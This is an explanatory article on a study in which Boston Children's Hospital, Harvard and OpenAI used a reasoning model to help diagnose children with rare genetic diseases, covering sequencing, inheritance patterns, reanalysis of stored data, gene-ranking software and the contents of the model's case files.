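# How Boston Children's Hospital used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research to help diagnose 18 patients with rare diseases

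## Why genome sequencing can leave a child without a diagnosis

Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI gave an AI model de-identified records from 376 rare-disease cases that earlier testing had not solved. The model proposed genetic causes, specialists checked them, and physicians diagnosed 18 patients, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). The journal NEJM AI published the study on 18 June 2026.

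More than 350 million people live with one of over 10,000 rare diseases, according to ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. The search for a diagnosis takes six years on average. Most of these diseases have a genetic cause and most begin in childhood, so sequencing a child's DNA is an obvious way to look for a diagnosis. Yet OpenAI estimates that roughly half of people with rare diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review.

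### Genes, variants and the size of the search

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for making a protein. Sequencing reads the order of the bases, and software then compares the result with a standard reference sequence. Each place where the person's DNA differs from the reference is called a variant. Most variants are harmless, but a few stop a gene from working or change what its protein does, and sometimes a single one is enough to cause a disease.

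Genetic tests differ in how much DNA they cover. A gene panel covers a chosen set of genes, from two to more than a thousand, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Different approaches to gene sequencing*. Exome sequencing covers the exons, the parts that code for protein, in all genes. Exons make up only about 1% of a person's DNA but contain most of the known disease-causing variants, so MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site, calls exome sequencing an efficient way to search. Genome sequencing covers nearly all of a person's DNA, including the long stretches between and inside genes that don't code for protein.

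Alan Beggs, who directs the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's, described the scale of the problem at a July 2026 panel discussion, transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). The genome has roughly 3 billion bases and some 20,000 genes. Researchers have linked between 8,000 and 9,000 of those genes to disease. More than half of all genes therefore have no known disease, and even a clearly damaging variant in one of them cannot yet explain why a child is ill. One person's variants fill a file of perhaps 500,000 rows. An analyst first removes variants that are common in the population, since these are unlikely to cause a rare disease, but several thousand remain, sometimes as many as 10,000.

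A person then has to investigate each serious possibility. Catherine Brownstein, scientific director of the Manton Center's Gene Discovery Core, said on the same panel that this involves checking the databases to see whether the variant is more common than it looked, checking whether it is likely to harm the protein, and reading the papers about the gene. After several hours, the investigator may find that the variant cannot be the cause.

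### What the parents' DNA adds

The most useful way to shorten the list is to sequence the parents too. Geneticists call the combined data from a child and both biological parents a trio. A person has two copies of almost every gene, one from each parent, and a trio shows which variants came from which parent. Analysts use it to look for a few patterns, which MedlinePlus' *What are the different ways a genetic condition can be inherited?* explains in plain language.

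A de novo variant is one that a child has but neither parent does. It arose in an egg or sperm cell or early in development. In a dominant condition, one altered copy of the gene is enough to cause disease, so a de novo variant can explain why a child is sick when the family has no history of the illness. Brownstein called these variants a good place to start, but everybody carries some and nearly all of them are harmless.

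A recessive condition, such as cystic fibrosis, occurs only when both copies of a gene are damaged. Typically, each parent is healthy but carries one damaged copy, and the child inherits both. The two variants may be identical or different. If they are different, comparing the child's genome with both parents' genomes can show where each variant came from. If one came from each parent, the child has no working copy. If both came from the mother, the father's copy is still intact and the gene is probably not the cause.

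X-linked conditions, such as hemophilia, involve genes on the X chromosome. A boy has only one X, which he gets from his mother, so one altered copy of a gene can make him ill while his mother, who has a second X, has mild symptoms or none. The analyst therefore looks for a rare variant on a boy's X chromosome that his mother also carries. Girls can also have X-linked conditions, usually in milder form.

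A European project shows how often each inheritance pattern can occur in cases that earlier testing missed. In *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses*, Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from 6,004 families without a diagnosis and found one for 506 of them. The condition was dominant in 306 families, recessive in 137 and X-linked in 42. Another 16 had variants in mitochondrial DNA, a small, separate set of DNA that children inherit only from their mothers. Four people had two genetic diseases, and in one person two genes acted together. For about two-thirds of the 6,004 families, the team had data from the patient alone, which made de novo variants especially hard to confirm.

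### Why a test can find nothing

Sequencing produces a list of variants, which an analyst then has to match to the child's illness. To do this, the analyst needs a description of the illness that a computer can compare with descriptions of known diseases. Analysts usually write this description using the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary with a code for each clinical feature. For example, HPO has one term for weakness and another for foot drop, in which weak ankle muscles let the front of the foot hang.

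The match can succeed only if someone has already linked the gene to a disease. In many clinical exome tests, the laboratory sequences every gene but analyses only those with a known link to the patient's features, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Whole exome sequencing*. The lists of such genes grow quickly. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* reports that OMIM, a standard catalogue of genetic diseases, gains about 200 entries a year. Robertson, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendations for the re-analysis of existing genomic data from patients with epilepsy* that Australian laboratories' epilepsy list gained 244 genes in two and a half years, compared with a median of 27 for similar lists.

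In a hypothetical case, a four-year-old girl has seizures and weak muscles and does not speak. In 2022 a laboratory sequences her and her parents and finds a de novo variant that cuts short the protein made from a certain gene. Nobody has yet linked that gene to a disease, so the laboratory cannot name the variant as the cause, and the family gets a negative report. In 2024 a research group publishes a paper on nine unrelated children who have the same symptoms and de novo variants that damage the same gene. An analyst then reviews the girl's 2022 data, without sequencing her genome again, and classifies her variant as likely to cause disease. A clinical laboratory confirms the finding, and her doctor gives the family a diagnosis.

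In *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes* (2022), researchers reanalysed the data of 553 patients they had studied in 2020 and found the cause of disease in 33. Eight of those diagnoses depended on new OMIM entries. One patient, whose development had stopped and whose cerebellum was shrinking, had two different damaging variants in *GEMIN5*, and OMIM created the entry for that disease only in May 2021. Laurie and colleagues describe a young man with severe developmental delay whose 20-year search ended with a de novo variant in *MN1*, a gene that researchers linked to disease only after his first analysis.

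Sometimes sequencing finds an unfamiliar variant in a familiar gene. Laboratories assess the evidence on each variant using professional rules called the ACMG/AMP criteria. If there is too little evidence, they classify it as a variant of uncertain significance, which is not enough for a diagnosis. Many laboratories then record their classifications in ClinVar, a public database that holds more than four million submitted interpretations. A second patient with the same variant and the same illness can provide enough evidence for a firm classification. If a supposedly harmful variant turns up repeatedly in healthy people, that is evidence against it causing disease.

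Laurie and colleagues examined why earlier analyses had passed over 461 small variants that turned out to cause disease. Only 67 were in newly discovered disease genes. Another 117 had gained a new or changed ClinVar entry since 2018, and 207 were not in ClinVar until the project's own experts judged them harmful. ClinVar already listed the remaining 70 as disease-causing, but whoever first looked at them had decided that the patient's features did not fit the disease well enough.

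A test may also be unable to detect the kind of genetic change that causes a child's disease. The comparison below draws on Robertson and colleagues and on Caelles-Gramunt and Pijuan's *Genomic Strategies in Pediatric Care* (2026). The genome row refers to the usual method, in which machines read DNA in short fragments and software pieces them together.

| Test | What the laboratory reads | What can escape it |
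|---|---|---|
| Gene panel | The coding parts of a chosen list of genes | Any gene outside the list, including those linked to the disease later |
| Exome | The coding parts of about 20,000 genes | Variants outside the coding parts, many large rearrangements, regions that sequence poorly |
| Genome | Nearly all DNA, coding and non-coding | Some repeat expansions (short sequences that recur too many times), complex rearrangements, variants in repetitive regions |

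Beyond the 461 small variants, the European team found 88 variants of types that standard analysis often misses, mostly deletions and duplications. One was a deletion of about 200 bases in *APC*, a gene behind an inherited bowel-cancer syndrome. Doctors had suspected that gene because of the family history, but the routine test had no probe at the site of the deletion. A variant can also be mosaic, meaning that only some of the body's cells carry it. In one man with an asymmetrical face and legs, the causal variant appeared in just 13% of the DNA fragments that covered the site. His doctors had never considered the correct group of diseases because they thought his left side was underdeveloped, when in fact his right side had overgrown.

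Errors in data processing are a more ordinary cause. In 2014 a laboratory sequenced the exome of a girl whose doctors suspected Rett syndrome. Its analysts paid special attention to *MECP2*, the gene for that condition, but found nothing. Cells make more than one version of the MECP2 protein. Her variant cuts short the version that the brain uses, but the software had assessed it against a less relevant one, where it fell in a non-coding stretch and looked harmless. The European team found the variant in the same data almost eight years later.

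Many children go without a diagnosis because the relevant gene or variant is not yet understood, but many others have a cause that a different analysis might have caught at the outset. Microsoft's *Talos*, which describes an automated tool for re-examining stored genomes, reports 241 new diagnoses among 4,735 people. New links between genes and diseases accounted for 32% of them, and new evidence about particular variants for 22%. The other 45% came from better filtering and analysis, which included examining types of variant that nobody had examined the first time and widening filters that analysts had set too narrowly. The share was larger in the 2022 study, where 25 of the 33 new answers were variants that the earlier processing had missed.

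Scattered records make these problems worse. OpenAI points out that a patient's clinical description, test results and family history can sit in separate databases with different identifiers and vocabularies, and that these are so hard to link that specialists can miss a diagnosis. Clinicians often cannot access the raw sequence data, which the testing laboratory holds. The laboratory may never learn that a child has developed a new symptom, although Robertson and colleagues note that for some families a late symptom provides the information missing for a diagnosis.

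Some illnesses also have no single-gene cause. Many conditions result from several genes acting together, or from genes and environment combined; MedlinePlus gives schizophrenia and type 2 diabetes as examples. Epilepsy can follow an infection, an injury or a stroke, and even among severe epilepsies, researchers attribute at most about 40% to one gene. A family can't tell from a negative report which of these situations they are in.

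### Looking again at stored data

Analysts can return to stored sequence data at any time. Reanalysis means examining those data again using newer knowledge or better methods. The term has no universally agreed definition, and it can mean anything from updating the description of the patient to rerunning the software or reconsidering one doubtful variant.

Researchers measure success by diagnostic yield, the share of cases examined that end in a confirmed diagnosis. A review of 29 studies that reanalyzed unsolved cases found a pooled yield of 10%, with a median gap of about two years since the first analysis. Microsoft reports a yield of 5.1% for its tool, while the clinic in *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses with exome and genome sequencing* found a cause in 32 of the 97 trios it re-examined, or 33%. That clinic reopened only about a tenth of its cases, presumably the more promising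 ones. A yield is hard to interpret without knowing which patients were included and how thoroughly their cases had already been studied.

Most stored genomes are never reanalyzed, because the work is still largely manual and there are few specialists. In a study by Laurie and colleagues, reviewers needed about 43 minutes per patient, even after software had cut the list to an average of nine variants. Analysts spend much of their time reading, and the Boston team gave that part of the job to a reasoning model with web access. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. With web access, it can also look up pages between steps and use what it finds to decide what to search for next.

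## The hospital's unsolved cases and earlier ways of revisiting them

The unsolved cases had built up over 10 to 15 years at the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research. An orphan disease is a rare disease, defined in the United States as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people. The hospital and the Manton Foundation set up the center in 2008, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *The Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research*. The center connects clinicians and scientists from across the hospital and has no building of its own.

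The idea came from newborn intensive care. Brownstein (2024) explains in *Investigating the Genetic and Biological Mechanisms That Predispose to Early-Onset Psychotic Illnesses* that infants were arriving with what looked like genetic disorders, and to follow them up through research, someone had to find an existing study that would take them or the hospital had to create one. The center's Gene Discovery Core now enrolls people of any age with a rare or unknown condition, along with their relatives. It stores their DNA, tissue samples, and medical and family histories, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *About the Gene Discovery Core (GDC)*. Families pay nothing and can take part by mail and phone. One person who got an answer this way was 91 years old and came from a family that had lived with the condition for three generations.

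Published counts of the center's patients differ. Brownstein's December 2024 slides list 6,700 participants from 53 countries, while NBC News reports over 3,500 individuals. At a panel hosted by OpenAI in July 2026, Beggs said 5,000 families were enrolled, and Brownstein said there were about 3,100 cases. Some counts include healthy parents and siblings, but that can't fully explain the differences, because 5,000 families would normally include far more than 6,700 people. Beggs estimated that perhaps 2,000 families still lack a diagnosis, more than five times the number of cases in the study.

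### How an analyst works through one case

Brownstein told the panel that she tries to approach each case with an open mind. She starts with genes already linked to disease, in case an earlier analyst missed something, and then widens the search. If she has a trio, she looks for de novo variants and for genes in which the child inherited a damaged copy from each parent. She then looks for larger changes, in which a stretch of DNA is missing (a deletion) or present in extra copies (a duplication). Healthy people carry many of these too, so finding one does little to establish the cause of a patient's disease.

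Each promising variant then needs its own investigation. Suppose a boy with weak legs has two rare variants in a muscle gene, one from each parent. The analyst checks how common they are, looks up their predicted effect on the protein and finds papers linking the gene to a disease much like the boy's. Then a larger database shows that 2% of people in one part of the world carry one of the variants, which makes it far too common to cause a severe childhood disease. The analyst drops the gene and goes back to the list.

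Even after filtering, that list can include variants in 500 to 1,000 genes. Beggs said that he and Brownstein each know a different small set of disease genes well, but neither knows all 8,000 or so. So they have to read about most candidates from scratch. Brownstein said that people tire of going through search results on PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and feel they have done a great job when they reach page four.

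At the 43 minutes per patient that Laurie and colleagues' reviewers took, one person working full-time would need roughly nine months to go through 2,000 cases once. If each case instead involved five candidates that took three hours apiece, the review would take around 15 years. New findings would appear throughout, so the first reviews would be out of date before the last ones were finished. Meanwhile, sequencing has become cheap enough that a hospital can collect data much faster than its analysts can interpret them. Beggs put the price of a genome at under $1,000, a fraction of the cost of a typical MRI scan.

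One boy's case shows that later testing can find a cause that earlier tests did not. He began to trip during sports at about nine, and his hands trembled. Specialists at three hospitals found nerve damage but not its cause, and an exome test at 12 gave no answer. Five years later, the Manton Center sequenced his genome and found that both copies of his *SORD* gene were damaged, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *The Manton Center for Orphan Diseases*. Researchers had only recently linked the gene to disease. The diagnosis meant he might be treated with a new drug that was then awaiting approval.

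### The four groups

The team chose 376 cases from four groups: 200 sudden deaths in childhood, 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 61 people with neuromuscular disease and 15 young people with early psychosis. According to OpenAI, many of the cases had already gone through several commercial or hospital analysis systems, and teams from different specialties had discussed them. The hospital had published research on larger groups of patients with three of these four kinds of condition. It is unclear how many of the 376 were in those studies, but the papers give a good idea of what earlier testing could and could not find.

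Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics (SUDP) is the sudden death of a child that remains unexplained after an autopsy and an investigation of the scene. Richard Goldstein directs the hospital's program on these deaths. The main earlier study, *Genetic Determinants of Sudden Unexpected Death in Pediatrics* (Koh, Haghighi and colleagues, 2022), sequenced the exomes of 352 children. Most had died before their first birthday, with sudden infant death syndrome as the official explanation. The researchers examined 294 genes that could plausibly contribute to sudden death. For 73 children, they also had DNA from both parents and searched the whole exome.

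They found a variant that probably contributed to the death in 37 children, or 11%. Only 16 of the 37 had a variant that was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, the two ACMG/AMP classes strong enough to support a diagnosis. The other 21 had variants of uncertain significance that the researchers thought were probably harmful. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *Sudden, unexplained child deaths often have a genetic cause*, some children with variants in epilepsy genes had had seizures during a fever. These were a possible warning sign, but they are so common in young children that no one would have been alarmed.

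Eight of the 37 findings came from searching the whole exome in the 73 trios. For the other 279 children, the study covered only the 294 chosen genes, so a broader search might still find something. That search would be harder without the parents' DNA, which will never be available for some children. In *The role of sodium channels in sudden unexpected death in pediatrics*, a smaller study from the hospital, 42 children had no parental samples. Some of them came from a San Diego registry that had not collected the parents' DNA and did not allow researchers to contact families again. The SUDC Foundation (2026) announced funding for Goldstein and two colleagues to continue work on these deaths by combining further genetic analysis with studies of the children's metabolism.

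**Neuromuscular disease.** This is Beggs's own field, and his laboratory has long collected cases of congenital myopathy, a family of inherited muscle diseases that usually begin at or near birth. *Correlating Testing for Rare Genetic Variants with a Broad Clinicopathologic Spectrum* reported that his group had solved 739 of 1,219 cases, or 61%. Its methods ranged from single-gene tests to genome sequencing and RNA sequencing, which shows how cells are using their genes. The other 480 people still had no answer after unusually thorough study.

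Muscle diseases are hard to recognize from symptoms alone. *Retrospective Cohort Analysis of Clinical, Molecular, and Histopathologic Characteristics of 275 Patients* (Hildebrandt, Genetti and colleagues, 2025) covers people with nemaline myopathy, which can leave a newborn too weak to breathe or cause only mild weakness in a young adult's hands and feet. *Exome sequencing in undiagnosed congenital myopathy reveals new genes* describes a project outside the hospital that found a conclusive diagnosis for 123 of 310 families. The cause was a known myopathy gene with the expected symptoms in only 44 of the 123 families, and a known gene with unusual symptoms in another 55. An analyst looking only for textbook cases would have missed many of these diagnoses.

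**Early psychosis.** Psychosis is rare in children, and doctors may mistake it for a phase or blame it on bullying or bad parenting. Boston Children's Hospital's *Children with psychotic symptoms may merit genetic testing, finds study* describes a boy who, at six, began seeing ghosts and hearing voices telling him to hurt himself and others. A genetic test showed he was missing one copy of a small region of chromosome 16.

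That test was a chromosomal microarray, which detects missing or extra stretches of DNA but does not read the sequence base by base. Brownstein and Elise Douard of the Université de Montréal led a study of 137 of the hospital's patients who had taken the test, published as *Similar Rates of Deleterious Copy Number Variants in Early-Onset Psychosis and Autism*. Eleven of them, or 8%, had a deletion or duplication already linked to neurodevelopmental or psychiatric illness. The rate was 3.5% among people with autism and 1.6% in the general population. Some people in the general population carry the same changes, so finding one does not always fully explain a child's illness.

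Sequencing had produced less. *Children with Early-Onset Psychosis Have Increased Burden of Rare GRIN2A Variants* (Hojlo, Ghebrelul and colleagues, 2023) compared the exomes of 34 patients with those of 34 healthy parents from other families, focusing on ten genes associated with schizophrenia in adults. Seven patients and none of the parents had a rare variant in *GRIN2A*, a gene for part of a receptor in the brain. Under the ACMG/AMP criteria, six of the variants were likely benign and the seventh was of uncertain significance. They may add to a person's risk, but none was enough to diagnose a patient. Brownstein's slides include individual successes, such as a de novo variant in *ATP1A3* in a boy who heard voices commanding him to hurt himself.

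The earlier testing of the 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions is the least well documented. At least one of their cases was very old. Brownstein recalled that it was about number 151 in the center's files and that the team had examined it several times. Sequencing generally works best for these conditions. In *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders*, researchers sequenced the exomes of 1,577 patients and found a cause for 42% of those with neurodevelopmental disorders, compared with 22% of the rest.

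The chances of a diagnosis therefore varied widely between groups before anyone ran the model. More than half of the 376 cases were sudden deaths, and earlier sequencing had explained roughly one in ten such deaths, even on a generous count. Any overall yield would depend heavily on that group.

### What reanalysis had achieved without language models

The most useful comparison for the Boston study involves some of the Manton Center's own patients. Monica Wojcik, the center's medical director, and her colleagues sequenced the genomes of 744 families, most of whom had already had an exome test that found nothing. They diagnosed 29% of the families. Reanalyzing the old exome data would have been enough to diagnose 18%, and extra software that looked for deletions, duplications or mitochondrial variants in those data would have diagnosed another 3%. Only the remaining 8% needed genome sequencing.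 The researchers could therefore have made nearly three-quarters of the diagnoses from data they already had.

*Exome sequencing (ES) of a pediatric cohort with chronic endocrine diseases* reports on 106 patients with long-term hormone disorders. The first analysis found a cause in 32, and a reanalysis of the unsolved cases after two years raised the total to 37. Five patients had variants in genes that nobody had linked to a single-gene disease at the time of the first analysis. International collaborations later established a probable link.

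More intensive research can explain many more cases. In *Lessons learned from additional research analyses of unsolved clinical exome cases*, a research laboratory studied 74 families whose cases a clinical laboratory had not solved. Its analysts sequenced more relatives, tested every pattern of inheritance and searched for deletions and duplications as well as small variants. They found a likely cause in 27 families, or 38 if they included genes for which they had evidence from only one family.

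| Study | Cases without a diagnosis | New findings |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4,735 people | 241 (5%) |
| *Exome sequencing (ES) of a pediatric cohort with chronic endocrine diseases* | 74 patients, two years after a first exome | 5 (7%) |
| Laurie and colleagues | 6,004 families | 506 (8%) |
| *Lessons learned from additional research analyses of unsolved clinical exome cases* | 74 families, with more relatives sequenced | 27 (36%), likely causes |

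Much of the difference comes from how thoroughly the cases had already been analyzed. A first good analysis solves the easy cases, and a second solves those that depended on a recent discovery or were missed through a simple oversight, so the remaining cases are harder on average. OpenAI notes that reanalysis of heavily reviewed cases usually diagnoses fewer than 10% of them, and that higher yields tend to come from studies that include new cases or well-known disorders awaiting genetic confirmation. The 74 families in the last row had been through a clinical laboratory, where analysts work to a deadline and follow a fixed procedure, but not through years of research.

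The diagnostic yield also depends on the standard of proof. A "likely cause" in a research paper can be a variant that no clinical laboratory would yet report to a family. The Manton Center distinguishes between the two. In one study of more than 150 patients, it counted diagnoses for 16% and listed another 13% as having a candidate that still needed investigation. Counting those candidates as diagnoses would have nearly doubled the yield.

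### Software that ranks genes

For more than a decade, analysts have used programs that sort a patient's variants and list the most suspicious genes first. One of the best known, Exomiser, is free. The user supplies the patient's variants and a list of HPO terms. Exomiser discards variants that are too common or do not fit the suspected pattern of inheritance, then gives each remaining gene two scores. One depends on how rare the variant is and how badly it is predicted to damage the protein. The other measures how closely the patient's features resemble those of diseases already linked to the gene.

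The features do not have to match exactly. HPO arranges its terms in a hierarchy, so a patient with foot drop partly matches a disease whose entry lists only weakness in the lower legs. An unusual shared feature counts for more than a common one, such as developmental delay. If a gene has no known human disease, Exomiser can look for similar features in mice or fish with a damaged version of the gene, or in diseases caused by genes whose proteins work closely with its own. It then combines the scores for damage and resemblance. A gene that scores 0.8 for damage and 0.9 for resemblance would normally rank above one that scores 0.95 and 0.3.

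A team led by researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston developed AI-MARRVEL, which uses similar information but learns how to weigh it. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, to distinguish causal variants from the others in patients with known diagnoses. The program can pick up combinations that a fixed formula might miss. For example, it could learn that a moderately damaging variant deserves attention when it is de novo and the gene rarely tolerates change.

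These programs are quick and consistent, and a laboratory can rerun them cheaply whenever the databases change. But they can only use knowledge that someone has entered in a suitable format. In the hypothetical case of the girl with seizures, a ranking program would have flagged her variant as rare and damaging in 2022, but it would have had no human disease to compare her with. Even after the 2024 paper, her gene might have stayed low on the list until a curator added the new disease to a database. The programs also work less well for patients with unusual symptoms. Many of the myopathy families with a known gene but atypical signs would have scored poorly for resemblance to the known disease.

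A ranking also leaves most of the reading to the analyst, who still has to find out whether the top gene makes sense for the particular child. Beggs has also worked on describing patients' symptoms faster, and one of his publications covers the use of language-processing software to do this.

### Language models and rare disease

A large language model can read a case report without waiting for a curator to turn it into database entries, and can explain in ordinary prose why a gene might fit. Cathy Shyr of Vanderbilt University Medical Center said in VUMC's *AI tools could shorten diagnostic odyssey for patients with rare diseases* (2025) that models had performed well on written case challenges. But experts prepare those cases and usually pick out the details that matter. A real patient's record contains years of notes, many irrelevant and some wrong.

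Shyr and her colleagues therefore tested models on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for people whose illnesses other doctors have been unable to explain. They gave the models the available clinical information, checked whether the answers included the patient's final diagnosis, and compared the results with those of past clinical reviews. They published the study in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025. The Boston team, by contrast, also gave its model a table of each patient's genetic variants and asked it to identify the one responsible.

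## What patient information the model was given

On 4 March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a consortium of research institutions to which it committed $50 million in grants, computing credits and access to its models. Harvard and Boston Children's joined. According to OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), their researchers would use the money to diagnose patients faster, especially those with rare diseases. Brownstein received one of the grants, though OpenAI did not announce its size. The following week she told The Harvard Crimson that she had been working with an OpenAI engineer and that they had possible diagnoses for "a handful of individuals" who were previously undiagnosed.

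Brownstein had already tried language models for several parts of her job, starting with turning patients' descriptions of their symptoms into HPO terms. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Gene Hunting with o1-pro*, a podcast interview from around the end of 2024, she described using ChatGPT to help cut a list of 20 candidate genes to three in about an hour and a half. By then she had an earlier, smaller grant from OpenAI for ChatGPT Pro, and she wanted to learn, among other things, how little data a diagnosis requires.

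The team gave the model a short file on each patient instead of everything the hospital held. These files took a lot of work to prepare. At the July 2026 panel, an audience member asked how much of the result came from the model's reasoning and how much from giving it the right data. Suyash Shringarpure, a statistical geneticist at OpenAI who co-wrote the study, could not separate the two but said that bringing the data together was "definitely important".

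### What each case file held

OpenAI lists four parts:

- HPO terms for the patient's clinical features
- a clinician's notes, in some cases, and any descriptive diagnosis
- basic details such as age and gender
- a filtered table of the patient's variants

The HPO terms described what was wrong with the patient. Some terms narrow the search much more than others. Brownstein's example of a very useful clue is alacrima, a lack of tears, because few conditions cause it, whereas many cause weakness. If a doctor didn't notice the lack of tears, or whoever chose the terms left it out, the model didn't receive that information.

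A descriptive diagnosis names an illness by its features rather than its cause. "Congenital myopathy", for example, can result from damage to any one of many genes. Notes can include details that are hard to record as codes, such as the order in which symptoms appeared. Age helps exclude diseases that begin much later in life, and a patient's sex matters for X-linked conditions.

Most files also included sequence data from both parents. For the rest, the model often could not distinguish a de novo variant from an inherited one.

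### What each column of the variant table is for

OpenAI says the table gave each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, its ClinVar classification, and the quality of the signal in each available family member.

The **rarity** column gives the share of people in large reference databases who have the variant. If a single copy of a variant always caused a severe disease and one person in 1,000 carried it, about 340,000 Americans would have the disease, too many for it to count as rare in the United States. An analyst can therefore rule that variant out as the cause of a rare dominant disease.

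Variants that cause recessive diseases can be much more common. If one person in 100 carries a damaged copy of a gene, both partners will be carriers in about one couple in 10,000. On average a quarter of their children will inherit both damaged copies, so the disease will affect only one child in 40,000.

The databases also cover some populations poorly. Brownstein pointed out that a variant can look rare only because researchers have sequenced few people from the patient's ethnic group.

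**Predicted effect.** Cells read the coding part of a gene in groups of three bases, and each group specifies one amino acid, a building block of the protein. A missense variant swaps one amino acid for another, which may do nothing or ruin the protein. A nonsense variant creates an early stop signal, so the cell makes a shortened protein or none. A frameshift adds or removes a number of bases that isn't a multiple of three, which shifts the grouping of all the bases after it. A synonymous variant changes a base but not the amino acid, and is usually harmless.

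Analysts therefore tend to suspect nonsense and frameshift variants, and they usually rank synonymous ones last. Missense variants are harder to judge, so analysts use programs that score the likely damage based on, for instance, whether other species have the same amino acid at that position. Brownstein warned against relying too heavily on these scores. Some variants that definitely cause disease would fail the usual cut-offs, because certain genes tolerate almost no change.

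**ClinVar classification.** If laboratories have already classified a variant as pathogenic, the analyst mainly has to check that the disease fits the patient and that the patient has enough damaged copies of the gene to be ill, since healthy carriers of recessive diseases also have pathogenic variants. A benign classification is a good reason to move on to other variants. An empty cell means only that nobody has submitted the variant to ClinVar, which is common for variants found in a single family.

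**Signal quality.** A sequencing machine makes mistakes, so it reads each stretch of DNA many times. The number of reads covering a position is called the depth. If a child has a variant on one of two copies of a gene, about half the reads should show it. A variant that appears in 30 of 62 reads is convincing, but one that appears in three of eight could be an error. Depth varies a lot within one person's data. In *A three-year follow-up study evaluating clinical utility of exome sequencing*, which re-examined 46 undiagnosed people, the average depth was 76 reads, but about 13% of the targeted bases had 20 or fewer.

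The parents' read depth matters as much as the child's. Suppose a father carries a variant on one of his two copies, but only six reads cover the position. There is a one-in-64 chance that all six come from his other copy, which would make his child's inherited variant look de novo. With 30 reads, the chance falls to about one in a billion. Errors with one-in-64 odds occur regularly in a list of several thousand variants.

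Low-quality results can occasionally be a clue. In one patient, the model inferred that a large piece of chromosome 22 was missing, partly from a run of low-quality results there.

### From 3 billion bases to a few thousand variants

A sequencing machine produces a file of short reads. Software works out where in the genome each read belongs, then lists the places where the person's genome differs from the reference. The table given to the model was a filtered version of that list and included none of the underlying reads.

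| Stage | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The genome | 3 billion bases |
| The list of variants | 500,000 rows, each with 20 to 30 columns |
| The filtered table | 1,000 to 10,000 variants, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes |

Beggs and Shringarpure gave these figures at OpenAI's panel. The middle one, 500,000 rows, is surprisingly low for a whole genome, since any two people differ at millions of places (The New York Times, 2026). Some filtering presumably happened before Beggs's count. Reducing the 500,000 rows to between 1,000 and 10,000 removes at least 98% of them.

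OpenAI's account gives no cut-offs for rarity or any other filter, so it is hard to judge how often the table left out the true cause. Several kinds of filter could remove it. A rarity limit of one person in 1,000 makes sense for a dominant disease but would delete the carrier variant in the recessive example above. A limit on predicted damage would delete the unusual variants that Brownstein warned about. A strict quality filter removes many errors but also real variants in parts of the genome that the machine reads badly.

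Filtering variants by inheritance carries a similar risk. *Diagnostic utility of exome sequencing followed by research reanalysis*, a study of brain malformations, includes a boy whose disease came from a single damaged copy of the gene *RELN*, inherited from his father. A filter that kept only de novo variants and genes in which both copies are damaged would have removed the variant that caused his disease.

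A looser filter keeps more of the disease-causing variants but leaves far more variants to review. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes a European project that used a very strict filter, keeping only rare variants already known to cause disease. Across 4,411 undiagnosed cases, this left an average of 1.45 variants per case, few enough for experts to check quickly. The project solved 120 cases, or 2.7%, but it could not find disease-causing variants that were new to the databases. The Boston team kept at least several hundred times as many variants per patient and used the model to search through them.

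### An invented case file

The patient, genes and numbers in this example are all invented. A real table would have thousands of rows.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Basic details | Girl, aged 7 |
| HPO terms | Foot drop; weakness in the lower legs; high-arched feet; hearing loss |
| Descriptive diagnosis | Suspected inherited nerve disease |
| Clinician's note | Began to trip at four. Hearing aids since six. Parents and older brother healthy. |

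The last three columns of her variant table give the number of reads that show the variant, out of all the reads at that position.

| Row | Gene and predicted effect | People who carry it | ClinVar | Girl | Mother | Father |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gene A, frameshift | 1 in 20,000 | Pathogenic | 31 of 64 | 28 of 59 | 0 of 61 |
| 2 | Gene A, missense | 1 in 5,000 | No entry | 29 of 60 | 0 of 57 | 33 of 66 |
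| 3 | Gene B, nonsense | None found | No entry | 4 of 11 | 0 of 52 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Gene C, missense | 1 in 150 | Pathogenic, for a recessive disease | 30 of 62 | 0 of 58 | 35 of 68 |

Row 3 stands out most because it lists a variant that nobody has seen before, that cuts a protein short, and that neither parent seems to have. But only 11 reads cover the position in the girl and only six in her father, so the variant may be a sequencing error, or she may have inherited it from him.

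The variant in row 4 is classified as pathogenic and has a strong signal. But the disease is recessive, and the girl has only one damaged copy of the gene, like her healthy father. As far as the table shows, she is a carrier.

Gene A is the only remaining candidate. The girl inherited one variant from her mother and a different one from her father, so both of her copies are altered, while each parent still has a normal copy. This is the usual pattern for a recessive disease with no family history. The weakest evidence is row 2, a missense variant that no laboratory has classified and that may be harmless. The table also doesn't include what Gene A does or whether damage to it could cause both weak legs and hearing loss, so someone has to read the research on the gene to find out.

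### What the files left out

The model did not get patients' full medical records, scans or laboratory tests. Shringarpure said he would like future models to work from all of these, together with the complete genome file, but that the team had not tested this. Some of the information could still reach the model indirectly. For instance, if a doctor had seen an abnormality on a brain scan, someone could have added the HPO term for it, but the model could not check the scan for anything the doctor had missed.

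OpenAI also lists four kinds of genetic change that the researchers did not systematically evaluate.

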